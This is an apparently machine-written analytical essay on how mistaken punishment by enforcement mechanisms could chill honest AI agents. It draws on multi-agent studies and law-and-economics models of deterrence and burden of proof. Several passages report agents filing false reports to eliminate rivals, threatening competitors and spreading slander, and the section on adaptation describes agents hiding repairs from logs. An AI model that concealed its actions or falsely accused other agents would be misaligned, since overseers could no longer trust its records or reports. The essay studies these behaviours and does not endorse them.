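# How honest AI agents behave when they can be punished by mistake

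## What does it mean for mistaken punishment to chill an honest AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal in a loop: it plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat this loop as what separates an agent from a language model that only answers a prompt. Agents increasingly work in environments shared with other people's and firms' agents, such as online markets, social platforms and code repositories. Whoever runs the environment sets rules, looks for violations and penalises the agents that seem responsible, some of which broke no rule. The prospect of mistaken punishment can discourage people from lawful and useful conduct, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Whether something similar happens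 to AI agents depends on how a penalty, or the threat of one, can change what a program does.

Contributors to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, already use coding agents to write much of its code, in parallel and on one codebase, as Reid and colleagues describe. Suppose that an agent on a project like this is sent to correct a date format and finds that a nightly backup job copies access keys into a public folder. The agent switches off the job, revokes the exposed keys and deletes the public copies. The project's rules allow any contributor to do this to stop a leak, and it protects everyone on the project. But the activity log shows an agent straying from its task, disabling a backup, cancelling credentials that other agents rely on and deleting files, and a saboteur could have left the same entries.

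Reading the log more closely does not necessarily help. The evaluation in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding unapproved AI agents on company computers, includes a "behavioural twin", a program that runs the same script as an AI agent, with the same shell and pattern of connections, and differs only in the remote service it contacts. A rule based on behaviour alone must flag both or neither. The paper is about telling agents from other software, not honest agents from dishonest ones, but the same reasoning applies. If two agents leave identical records, they can be told apart only by information from outside the record (who authorised the act, what the backup job was doing beforehand).

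### Sanctions and errors

The agent in the example is honest, meaning it follows the rules and tries to serve their purpose. An honest agent can still misread a log or break a build.

A sanction is a penalty that the environment imposes on an agent for a supposed violation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) sorts sanctions for AI agents into penalties on a reward or reputation score, limits on capability (the loss of a tool or a communication channel) and limits on participation, which run from segregation in a low-stakes pool through temporary exclusion to a permanent ban. An honest agent may face any of these by mistake. Quarantine, a temporary limit on an agent's influence, is easier to justify on thin evidence because it does not count as a finding of guilt, but an agent that cannot commit code for a week still loses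 a week of work. Removal is harsher. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulates three environments in which language-model agents compete and can report one another, and a removed agent earns nothing in any later round. In the simplest version, a single report is enough to remove its target.

A false positive is a sanction on an agent that did not violate the rules, or a flag that leads to such a sanction. A false negative is a violation that goes unsanctioned. Deterrence is the reduction in harmful acts that the prospect of a sanction causes. The chilling effect is the reduction in permitted and useful acts that the prospect of a mistaken sanction causes. Both occur only if the agent changes its conduct in response to penalties, so it is hard to get deterrence without risking a chilling effect.

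This worry already appears in the technical literature. Idowu and colleagues warn that aggressive sanctions against collusion could make agents so conservative that they stop cooperating in legitimate ways. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) contains a similar warning about reward penalties and risk-averse agents in financial markets. Neither warning is based on a measurement of the effect.

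### Why mistaken flags can outnumber correct ones

If 20 of 1,000 agents break the rules, a detector that flags 95% of the rule-breakers and 5% of the honest agents will flag 19 rule-breakers and 49 honest agents.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad agents | 19 | 1 |
| 980 honest agents | 49 | 931 |

Of the 68 flags, 49 (72%) fall on honest agents, even though the detector is working correctly. Honest agents are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few bad ones. Each honest agent still has only a 5% chance of being flagged, which is the risk to weigh against the value of a repair. The 72% matters to whoever has to decide how strong the evidence from a flag is.

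If *b* is the share of bad agents, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that fall on honest agents is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]. With the rates above, mistaken flags outnumber correct ones whenever fewer than one agent in twenty is bad. With 20 bad agents in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to fall below about 1.9% for correct flags to outnumber mistaken ones.

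Computer security researchers have long known this problem as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection in 2000, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test for it has a 1% false positive rate, about a hundred healthy people test positive for every sick one. Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate needs to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), which retells Axelsson's example, describes a detector of malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. The developers advised tolerating the false alarms and having human analysts sift them, since a stricter detector would miss real attacks. That advice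 is sensible when a false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes to dismiss, but much less so when the flag itself removes the agent.

The proportions in the example are not far-fetched. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe that watched an agent's calls for leaks caught 82% of the leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, yet only 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks. Population matters as much as the detector, however. Ye and Steinhardt made half of their agents bad, and in a population like that the detector from the table would be right in 95% of its flags. (Their simplest mechanism did far worse for another reason: in two of the three environments, false reports removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.)

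The more rounds an honest agent goes through, the more likely it is to be punished by mistake at least once. If each round carries a 1% risk of a mistaken sanction and the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The other 63% of honest agents receive at least one sanction, which is enough to eliminate them if the sanction is removal.

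Independence is a strong assumption, though. *Pre-Crime for Agents* sets a threshold to flag 5% of harmless calls. If those errors were independent, about 69% of episodes would have had at least one flag, but only 59% did, because flags cluster in the same episodes. With clustering, fewer agents are ever punished by mistake, but those that are get punished more often. In an extreme case, one honest agent in ten faces a 10% risk per round and the others face none. The average risk is still 1%, but after 100 rounds nearly every agent in the exposed tenth has been punished, which is about 10% of honest agents instead of 63%. An agent that keeps repairing other people's backup jobs would probably be in that tenth.

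### How a sanction can change conduct

Ye and Steinhardt write an agent's action as a draw from a policy, given everything the agent has observed and done so far: *a*ₜ ~ π( · | *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ). The policy π depends on the model's weights. The list after the bar is the agent's history, including its instructions, or as much of it as fits in the model's context. This standard notation is useful here because it leaves few ways for a sanction to affect the action. A sanction can work through reasoning, by changing the history; through training, by changing the policy; or through selection, by changing which policies remain in the population.

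An agent can respond to the threat of punishment by reasoning about what it has read. It reads in its instructions that unauthorised deletions lead to removal, or finds last week's warning in its notes, and picks a safer action. It doesn't need to feel afraid to do this. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, sets two conditions for an outside incentive to work: it must actually help or hinder the agent's goals, and the agent must learn of it while operating.

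Agents often don't learn that they have been punished. In *Deliberative Curation*, a proposal for governing knowledge bases that agents write together, Johnson (2026) points out that many agent architectures keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may be unaware of a sanction it received one round earlier. Reid and colleagues note that an agent also doesn't know an organisation's standards of conduct unless someone supplies them. Ye and Steinhardt put the norms in the prompt, but their simulations ran for fifteen rounds and the agents kept only the latest five in context, so a warning from round three would have been gone by round nine.

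Whether a sanction affects an agent's goals is more disputed. Reid and colleagues hold that dismissal and liability do not deter AI agents, which face no real consequences for breaking a rule. *How to Count AIs* takes the opposite view of competent agents, and *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) leaves open whether threats such as deregistration or a ban from certain activities would deter them. The answer depends largely on the agent's task. Dismissal hurts a person who has rent to pay, but removal matters to an AI agent's choices only if it interferes with what the agent is trying to do, as it does for a marketing agent instructed to win votes round after round. A ban from next week's work does not interfere with the goal of a sub-agent that exists to complete one task. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes long-lived orchestrating agents from single-task sub-agents when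 it considers disapproval from other agents, and it treats the effect of such disapproval on later conduct as unknown.

A penalty in the training signal changes the model's weights, so the model may later avoid an act even with no rule in its context and no record of the penalty. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues on simulated pricing agents that learned by trial and error and began to collude tacitly. When the researchers added a penalty for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it approached zero as the penalty grew. The penalty applied whatever the reason for the high price, so a seller with an honest reason to charge more would have received it too.

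Training can also produce something close to a chill by accident. *RLNVR* (2025) trained a language model on unverified real-world feedback, with penalties for echoing, repetition, low diversity and other faults. Together the penalties so outweighed the rewards that the model settled on echoing simple text as the safest output, even though echoing was itself penalized. The developers had to cut the penalties by 60 to 75%. This is one team's account of repairing a training run, not a controlled comparison, but it shows how a model can shift away from useful output without understanding what a sanction is.

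*Deviant Machines* (2026), a comparison of incidents involving AI systems, distinguishes classical deterrence from the effect of training penalties. Classical deterrence requires an agent to anticipate a sanction, and the paper finds no example of it in its incidents, but it regards the effect of training penalties as experimentally established. The distinction matters because evidence that training changes a model is not evidence that a deployed agent will weigh a threat it reads about.

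Selection can make unfamiliar repairs rarer without any agent changing its behaviour. If a platform removes the agents that attempt such repairs at a higher rate than it removes others, a smaller share of the remaining agents attempt them. Operators who copy the survivors' settings speed this up. Reid and colleagues call the way repeated interaction favours some strategies over others "adaptation pressures", but an individual agent adapts, in the sense of changing its conduct, only through reasoning or training. A platform could not tell selection from a chilling effect just by counting repairs. It would have to follow the same agents over time, or run the same agent with and without the threat.

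Mistaken punishment therefore cannot chill an agent that has no memory, no training signal and no knowledge of the rules. Such an agent is as likely to repair the backup job tomorrow as it is today, however many of its predecessors the platform removed for doing so. Punishment cannot deter it either, so Johnson concludes that sanctions on agents without memory have to work as access controls, which the system enforces whether or not the agent has learned anything.

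"No memory" is a stricter condition than it sounds, because *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, includes revoked access tokens and learned skills in the stored state that shapes an agent's next action. Revoking a token only contains the agent if all that happens is a failed login. But the agent may read the error message, infer that someone objected to its last repair, and leave the next fault alone, in which case the sanction has also affected its reasoning.

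### Four ways to adapt

An honest agent that can adapt has several ways to lower its own risk. It can conform, doing what most other agents do because common behaviour is less likely to be flagged. It can avoid unusual but useful acts, such as by leaving the backup job alone even though it recognises that the keys are leaking. It can conceal, making the repair but keeping it out of the log or passing it off as routine maintenance. Or it can accuse first, reporting another agent because it expects that agent to report it. Concealment and preemptive accusation can also harm everyone else on the project by corrupting the records used in the next judgement of guilt.

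## How often do enforcement mechanisms punish honest agents?

The more often enforcement punishes honest agents by mistake, the more reason they have to protect themselves. Ye and Steinhardt measured how often this happens under five mechanisms, all of which rely on agents reporting one another and punish by removal. The mechanisms differ only in what happens between the report and the removal, but that difference strongly affects who is removed. In one environment, with the same kinds of agents, one mechanism removed rule-breakers roughly twice as fast as honest agents, while another did worse than picking agents at random.

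### The simulated environments

In the social media environment, 16 to 64 marketing agents each write one post per round for an assigned product. Sixty-four simulated users, also played by a language model, vote for the post they like best, and an agent's reward is the number of votes it receives. In the chatbot environment, two agents answer the same request, five simulated users choose between the answers, and the winner earns one point. In the fishing environment, 4 to 20 agents share a lake that holds up to 3,000 fish, and each may catch up to 100 per round. The stock regrows, but if it falls below 100, the fishery collapses and no agent earns anything more.

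The rules come from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use, and a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries. An agent that reports another gives its reason in writing. Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting eight times, with a different random seed each time.

A language model, GPT-5 mini, then read the transcripts and labelled whether each agent had broken a rule at any point in the run. A removal counts as a false positive if the agent had broken none, however it was trained or prompted. Among the agents that GPT-5 mini had cleared, a more expensive judge found violations by 13% of the social media agents, 28% of the chatbot agents and 37% of the fishing agents. If that judge was right, some of the removals counted as false positives hit agents that had broken a rule, and the measured false positive rates are probably a little too high.

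### Where the false reports came from

Ye and Steinhardt created the bad half of each population in two ways. One was finetuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrow set of examples. They finetuned a Qwen3 model on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, all unrelated to marketing, fishing or reporting. They trained its good counterpart the same amount on good advice and secure code, so the two models differ in the content of their examples.

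The other way was prompting. The mildest prompt told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints, but did not mention reporting. A stronger one hinted that the agent could use the enforcement mechanism to get rid of competitors, and the strongest told it to do this with the report tool. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that asked them to report the violations they saw.

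Earlier research found that models trained on bad data from a narrow area also misbehave in unrelated tasks. Ye and Steinhardt found that this misbehaviour extends to false accusations. In the social media and chatbot environments, the finetuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports, although nobody had trained or told the bad agents to lie about rivals. Some wrote down their motive, including one that planned to report a competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few sent private messages that threatened rivals or asked other agents to report a third party.

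The pattern held when Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. When they raised the number of bad training examples from 10,000 to 20,000, false reports in the social media environment also increased. The number of competitors made no clear difference. This could mean that false reporting is advantageous whenever the system allows it, or that these models weren't capable enough to adjust to the strength of the competition.

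The simplest mechanism, called Naive, removes an agent after one report. With finetuned bad agents, Naive removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in the social media and chatbot environments. In the fishing environment, the finetuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, and Naive removed bad agents faster than good ones. The difference is probably due to how the agents are rewarded. A marketing agent gains when any rival is removed, honest or not, because the rival's votes go to other agents. In fishing, an agent that takes too much lowers everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the real offender.

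However, shared interests don't protect honest agents from an accuser that ignores those interests. In the fishing environment, bad agents with the win-at-all-costs prompt filed false reports indiscriminately. Within three rounds they had eliminated most of the agents, including many whose restraint was keeping the lake stocked.

### Five ways to handle a report

Under Naive, an honest agent's safety depends entirely on what others write about it. The *Checked* mechanism adds a verifier, a very small language model (Qwen3-0.6B) that reads the rules, the reporter's reason and the target's actions over the last three rounds, and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Checked removes the target only if the score is 1. The verifier has no access to the target's written reasoning, as would be the case for most real platforms.

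Checked has two weaknesses. Every report has to be verified, and a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty. *Backfire* addresses the second weakness by removing any reporter whose report the verifier rejects.

Backfire also makes honest reporting risky, because it removes an agent whose report is rejected. For example, an honest marketing agent might report a rival for claiming that a blender is silent. If the verifier classifies the claim as ordinary exaggeration, it rejects the report and Backfire removes the reporter, even if the verifier is wrong. If the verifier rejects one in ten of an honest agent's reports, the agent has a 41% chance of removal by its fifth report (1 − 0.9⁵), while an agent that never reports anything can't be removed this way.

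*RepVote* replaces this all-or-nothing penalty with a reputation. Let *v* be the number of an agent's reports that the verifier has upheld and *f* the number it has rejected. The agent's reputation ρ is:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the mechanism adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the verifier examines the target only once that score reaches 2/3. The reputation of every agent that contributed to the score then changes according to the verdict, and the score returns to zero. One report from a new agent is therefore enough to trigger a check, but one from an agent with a poor record is not.

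An honest reporter with two upheld reports and one rejected report has a reputation of (2 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, the same as when it started. RepVote therefore lets an agent recover from an occasional mistake, but also from an occasional lie. A bad agent that files one false report for every two true ones keeps the same reputation indefinitely, because the formula uses only an agent's record, and its record is identical to the honest agent's.

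*EscRepVote* closes this loophole by making each rejected report cost more than the last. The first counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + 3(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

The honest reporter with two upheld reports and one rejected report now has 4 / (3 + 2 + 3) = 0.5. Ye and Steinhardt also analysed an intermediate formula in which every rejected report counts as three, with no escalation. It also gives 0.5, because the two formulas differ only from the second rejection onwards.

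| Upheld | Rejected | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The last two rows describe a reporter that is right nine times out of ten. Its reputation improves with experience under RepVote, but under EscRepVote it is back at its starting value after 20 reports and has fallen to 0.36 after 100. Ye and Steinhardt prove that if an agent's reports fail at any constant rate above zero, its reputation under EscRepVote eventually approaches zero, because the penalty grows with the square of the number of reports while the credit grows only in proportion to it. They present this as a defence against liars, but the proof does not depend on why the reports fail. The simulations ran for 15 rounds, which was probably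 too short for many honest agents to reach this point.

EscRepVote's penalty is much milder than Backfire's, though, because a rejected report never removes the reporter. An honest agent with a reputation of 0.5 can no longer trigger a check with a single report, so it has to report the target again or wait for another agent to report it. The main drawback is that a correct warning may go unchecked for a while.

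The choice of which actions to penalize matters as much as the size of the penalty. Johnson's proposed protocol for shared knowledge bases uses a similar formula, but it also lowers an agent's score for voting against the final decision. A reviewer that correctly opposes a mistaken majority therefore loses reputation, even though it has accused nobody.

### How well the mechanisms separated good agents from bad

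To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plotted the cumulative share of rule-breakers removed against the cumulative share of honest agents removed, round by round. Their score is the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would give, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If both shares grow at a steady pace, the score equals the rule-breakers' share divided by the honest agents' share, and a score of 2 means that the mechanism removes rule-breakers at twice the rate of honest agents.

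| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
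| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

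In five of the twelve settings, Naive scored below 1, so honest agents would have been safer there if the platform had removed agents at random. Even the tiny verifier in Checked helped in almost every setting.

Backfire has the lowest score in the table and some of the highest. It did best in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at or demanded the abuse of reports. Bad agents that lie constantly soon have a report rejected, and Backfire removes them for it. When bad agents lie less, honest mistakes and verifier errors make up a larger share of the rejections, and Backfire scored only 0.72 in the chatbot environment with finetuned bad agents. In the social media environment with the win-at-all-costs prompt, it removed about the same share of rule-breakers as EscRepVote but roughly twice the share of honest agents.

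EscRepVote came first or second in eleven of the twelve settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. In the other setting it came third, 0.01 behind RepVote. It also used less verifier computation than Checked in eight settings. A platform rarely knows in advance what kind of bad agents it will attract, so EscRepVote's consistent ranking is a good reason to prefer it to Backfire, even though Backfire scored higher at its best.

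Small differences between scores mean little, because the same mechanism can score differently when it is rerun. When Ye and Steinhardt tested different penalty sizes, they reran the standard version of EscRepVote with four seeds instead of eight. Its score with finetuned bad agents in the social media environment rose from 2.76 in the main experiment to 3.40. In the chatbot environment with the win-at-all-costs prompt, it fell from 3.93 to 3.13.

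Even when a mechanism scores well, many of the agents it removes are honest. If a population has equal numbers of rule-breakers and honest agents, and removal is steady, about 27% of the agents removed at a score of 2.76 are honest. At Naive's score of 1.10, the figure is 48%. With 20 rule-breakers in 1,000 agents, as in the earlier base-rate example, about 95% of the agents removed at a score of 2.76 would be honest. The score would probably change, though, because much of the false reporting came from bad agents and there would be fewer of them.

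### Whether the good agents grew more cautious

These results cover who files reports and who is removed. Ye and Steinhardt do not measure, in the main text or the appendices, whether the risk of mistaken punishment made good agents write blander posts or file fewer reports.

The agents also had little information that could have taught them to be cautious about reporting. At the start of each round, an agent saw a list of banned agents, but not who had reported them, on what grounds, or whether the verifier had agreed. The reporting instructions warned that the target might be banned but did not mention any risk to the reporter, although Backfire removed reporters whose reports failed. An honest agent could only have guessed at that risk from the list of bans. If reporting fell during a Backfire run, the removal of the most active reporters would be a more likely explanation than the remaining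 agents becoming afraid to report.

The published data might allow a partial check, such as comparing a good agent's reports before and after the platform banned other good agents.

### Suspicion without false reports

Honest agents can also come under suspicion when nobody is lying about them. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess as a team. On each turn the agents analysed four candidate moves, discussed them and voted. When the prompt did not mention imposters, the team finished with a median advantage of 198 centipawns, or about two pawns. In games where all the agents were told in the prompt that one of them might be an imposter, although none was, the median advantage fell to 46.5 centipawns. Agents accused each other, and some concluded that they must be the imposter themselves.

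The drop in advantage is weaker evidence than the accusations, because each condition had only 20 games and the warned teams chose the best move about as often as the unwarned ones (67% and 65%). The discussion changed more clearly, with warned agents spending nearly 80% more reasoning on each vote. The warning also helped teams that did have an imposter. Against the most damaging imposters, it turned a median disadvantage of 284.5 centipawns into an advantage of 145.

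When Le Mercier and colleagues replaced one team member with an honest agent that played chess badly, teammates that had been warned of an imposter treated the weak player as the imposter. Incompetence can look like sabotage to teammates that expect it, just as a repair can look like an attack in an activity log.

Capable models that judged the discussions from outside still accused honest agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro, given no examples to learn from, caught 39% of the imposters, and about 30% of its accusations were against honest agents. A frontier model shown a few labelled examples flagged between 6% and 13% of honest agents. A much smaller model trained specifically on these chess discussions did far better, flagging an honest agent only once in 40 games with no imposter. When Le Mercier and colleagues let it silently expel the agents it flagged, it expelled the imposter in 89% of games and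 only one honest agent across the whole set. A detector can therefore have a low false positive rate, at least when it is trained on thousands of labelled cases from the same task. Few platforms will have that many labelled cases for every kind of misconduct they want to punish.

Mistakes become much more common when agents have to accuse someone. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) simulates an elimination game in which three of ten agents are secretly traitors and the survivors must all vote each round on which player to remove. Loyal agents played by GPT-4o voted for a real traitor only 10% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right 37.5% of the time at the first vote, so the discussion seems to have led these agents away from the traitors. Loyal agents played by the other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, were right about 55% of the time. These are older models, and each played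 just ten games, with large variation between games.

An honest agent may be punished because another honest agent accused it. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which players give clues about a secret word and try to find the one player who doesn't know it. One honest player gave an odd clue, and another honest player called it suspicious. The guilty player repeated the accusation, and all five voted the innocent player out. This is a single game chosen as an illustration, but a mechanism that punishes false reporters would not work well here, because the guilty player only agreed with an honest mistake.

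False accusations sometimes fail. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents decide whether to cooperate partly based on public gossip. Two colluding agents always refused to cooperate, praised each other, and spread false criticism of the rest. With most of the language models tested, the colluders ended up worse off than the agents they slandered. The more capable models compared reports, discounted the invented criticism, and stopped cooperating with the colluders. Each agent decides for itself whom to trust, so many agents have to believe a false report before it does much damage, whereas under Naive none of them has to believe it.

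## When does the risk of mistaken punishment outweigh a good act?

A platform's error rate does not by itself settle whether an honest agent should risk an unusual act. The agent also has to consider what it would gain, and how much safer it would be if it did something ordinary instead. Economists of law enforcement have a simple model of this choice, in which an agent performs an act if

*g* > (*p* − *p*₀) × *s*

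Here *g* is what the agent gains from the act compared with ordinary conduct, *p* is the probability of a sanction if it performs the act, *p*₀ is the probability if it sticks to ordinary conduct, and *s* is the size of the sanction in the same units as *g*. Only the added probability, *p* − *p*₀, counts, because the agent faces *p*₀ either way.

Suppose a platform punishes ordinary conduct with probability 0.02, and agents can also choose a harmful act or an unusual beneficial one.

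| Act | Gain | Probability of sanction | Added probability | Agents stop if the sanction exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | 6 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 10.3 |
| Unusual beneficial act | 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 22.2 |
| Same beneficial act, worse detector | 4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 10.5 |

With the better detector, a sanction of 15 deters the harmful act without deterring the beneficial one. The harmful act adds 8.7 to an agent's expected sanctions, which is more than the agent gains from it, while the beneficial act adds only 2.7 and is still worth doing. If the sanction is below 10.3, agents do both, and if it is above 22.2, they do neither. With the worse detector, only a sanction between 10.3 and 10.5 works, and a platform that has to guess its agents' gains is unlikely to set one in that range. Once the probability of a sanction for the beneficial act passes about 0.41, no sanction works.

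More generally, a platform can deter the harmful act without also deterring the beneficial one only if the harmful act adds more risk of punishment per unit of gain. The gain from the harmful act here is 1.5 times as large, so the act must add more than 1.5 times as much risk. A detector that reads only the log can't distinguish the repair of the leaking backup job from sabotage, so both add the same risk. Any sanction heavy enough to stop the saboteur therefore also stops the repair, unless the honest agent gains more from the repair than the saboteur gains from the sabotage.

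It probably doesn't, because *g* includes only what the agent itself gains. Stopping the leak may save everyone else on the project a great deal, but that affects the agent's choice only if its instructions or training make it value their benefit.

### Why punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

False positives can also encourage harmful acts, because they leave agents with less to gain from behaving well. Suppose the platform starts to sanction ordinary conduct by mistake with a probability of 0.20. The harmful act now adds only 0.40 to an agent's risk of sanction, so the platform needs a sanction above 15 to deter it, up from 10.3.

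*Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998), an encyclopedia entry on mistaken verdicts, describes an argument that mistaken convictions and mistaken acquittals weaken deterrence in the same way, because both narrow the gap between the risk of punishment for breaking the law and the risk for obeying it. If deterrence were the only concern, the best standard of proof would be the one that makes this gap as wide as possible. The entry attributes the argument to Ivan Png and to Polinsky and Shavell's *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law* (1989).

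The careless platform no longer discourages the unusual beneficial act, since that act is now no riskier than ordinary work. But its mistakes can discourage taking part at all. At a sanction of 15, every honest agent loses 3 per round on average, and an operator whose agent earns less than that would do better to withdraw it.

Often an agent can choose not only whether to act but how carefully, for example by running more checks before it revokes a key. Schwartz uses a driver choosing her speed to explain how legal mistakes affect care. Suppose that slowing down costs the driver 4 and prevents 6 of expected harm to others. If a court would hold her liable only half the time, slowing down saves her just 3, so she drives too fast. But slowing down also makes a court less likely to find her negligent. If a negligent driver must pay for the whole accident, she may gain enough from this to drive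 well below the sensible speed. Schwartz reports that the usual result is too much caution, unless courts' judgements vary very widely.

The excess caution depends on what the penalty covers. Schwartz retells Marcel Kahan's example of a fence around a cricket ground. A ten-foot fence is the best choice, but every court wrongly demands eleven feet. If the owner is liable only for balls that an eleven-foot fence would have stopped, the owner still sensibly builds ten feet, because the extra foot costs more than it saves. A platform could similarly charge an agent only for damage that the missing check would have prevented. But an agent that is removed loses everything even if the missing check would have prevented no damage, so an agent facing removal has good reason to add checks that are not worthwhile.

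### How strong the evidence should be

Civil courts in the United States usually ask whether the defendant is more likely than not to have done what the plaintiff claims. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, shows that this is generally the wrong standard if sanctions are meant to influence conduct and can also deter good acts. In his model, some people have an opportunity to do something harmful, and others have an opportunity to do something benign that looks similar. How much they gain from acting varies from person to person. An authority examines a share of these acts and imposes a sanction when the evidence is stronger than a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold leads to sanctions for more harmful acts, but also for more benign ones.

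The best threshold is one where a small change would do as much harm as good. Suppose lowering it slightly would deter *m* more harmful acts, each of which does damage *h* and gives the person who commits it *b*. It would also deter *k* more benign acts, each worth *v*. At the best threshold, *m*(*h* − *b*) = *kv*. The number of benign acts deterred, *k*, depends on how common those acts are, how fast false positives rise as the threshold falls, and how many people are close to giving the act up.

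If lowering the evidence threshold would deter 3 harmful acts that each gain the actor 6 but do 16 of damage, society gains 30. If it would also discourage 10 benign acts worth 4 each, society loses 40, more than it gains, so the threshold should stay where it is. Kaplow assumes that a benign act benefits only the person who does it, though he notes that the model could easily include benefits to others. For something like the backup repair, those benefits would make discouraging the act more harmful and justify demanding stronger evidence.

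This calculation doesn't use the probability that a particular suspect is guilty. Suppose a platform gains many security agents that would repair leaks under any penalty it could impose. Their repairs trigger flags, so the average flagged agent is now more likely to be innocent. But because these agents repair leaks whatever the threshold is, their arrival changes neither *m* nor *k*, and the best threshold stays the same.

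This argument works because Kaplow's basic model treats a sanction as a fine, which moves money without destroying anything. Removing an honest security agent, however, means losing its future repairs. Kaplow finds that such losses can either raise or lower the best threshold for evidence. A higher threshold doesn't always reduce them, because people then commit more acts, both harmful and benign, so there are more people to sanction.

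For the same reason, requiring stronger evidence can increase the number of mistaken sanctions. If 100 agents attempt a repair and the platform sanctions 40% of them, it makes 40 mistakes. If it requires better evidence and halves the rate to 20%, perhaps 400 agents will attempt the repair, and it will make 80 mistakes. The platform is better off with 300 more repairs, so judging it by the number of mistakes would be misleading. Similarly, if almost all the agents a platform sanctions are guilty, that may be because it has frightened honest agents away from anything that looks suspicious.

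Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, contrasts this with decisions about proposed conduct, such as whether to license a drug. The authority there only permits or forbids the act, so it should multiply the probability of each outcome by the benefit or harm involved. A platform that removes agents without memory faces a similar decision, because those agents don't react to the threat of removal. The right standard of proof therefore depends on whether the agents can adapt. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents, 28% of flags were correct. If leaving a bad agent in place does 50 units of harm and removing an honest one does 10, removing a flagged agent prevents 14 units of expected harm and causes 7.2, so the platform should remove it even though it is probably innocent. If a bad agent does only 20 units of harm, removal prevents 5.6 and is no longer worthwhile.

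An accusation can chill good acts even if it never leads to a sanction, because defending oneself is a burden. Kaplow makes this point about lawsuits that the defendant is almost certain to win. Suppose that a platform flags half of all repairs, quarantines each flagged agent during the review, and clears every one of them. If an agent loses 10 from a quarantine, its average loss from a repair is 5, which exceeds the gain of 4 in the first example, so the reviews chill the repair even though no agent is wrongly found guilty.

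### Patrols, investigations and audits

Kaplow's basic model covers monitoring, in which observers examine a share of all acts as they happen, as a program might scan a sample of code changes. A platform that wants more deterrence can scan more changes or accept weaker evidence. Accepting weaker evidence costs nothing, but the punishments it adds fall on innocent agents more often than the existing ones do. Scanning more changes keeps the share of punished agents who are innocent the same, so it discourages fewer good acts for the same deterrence.

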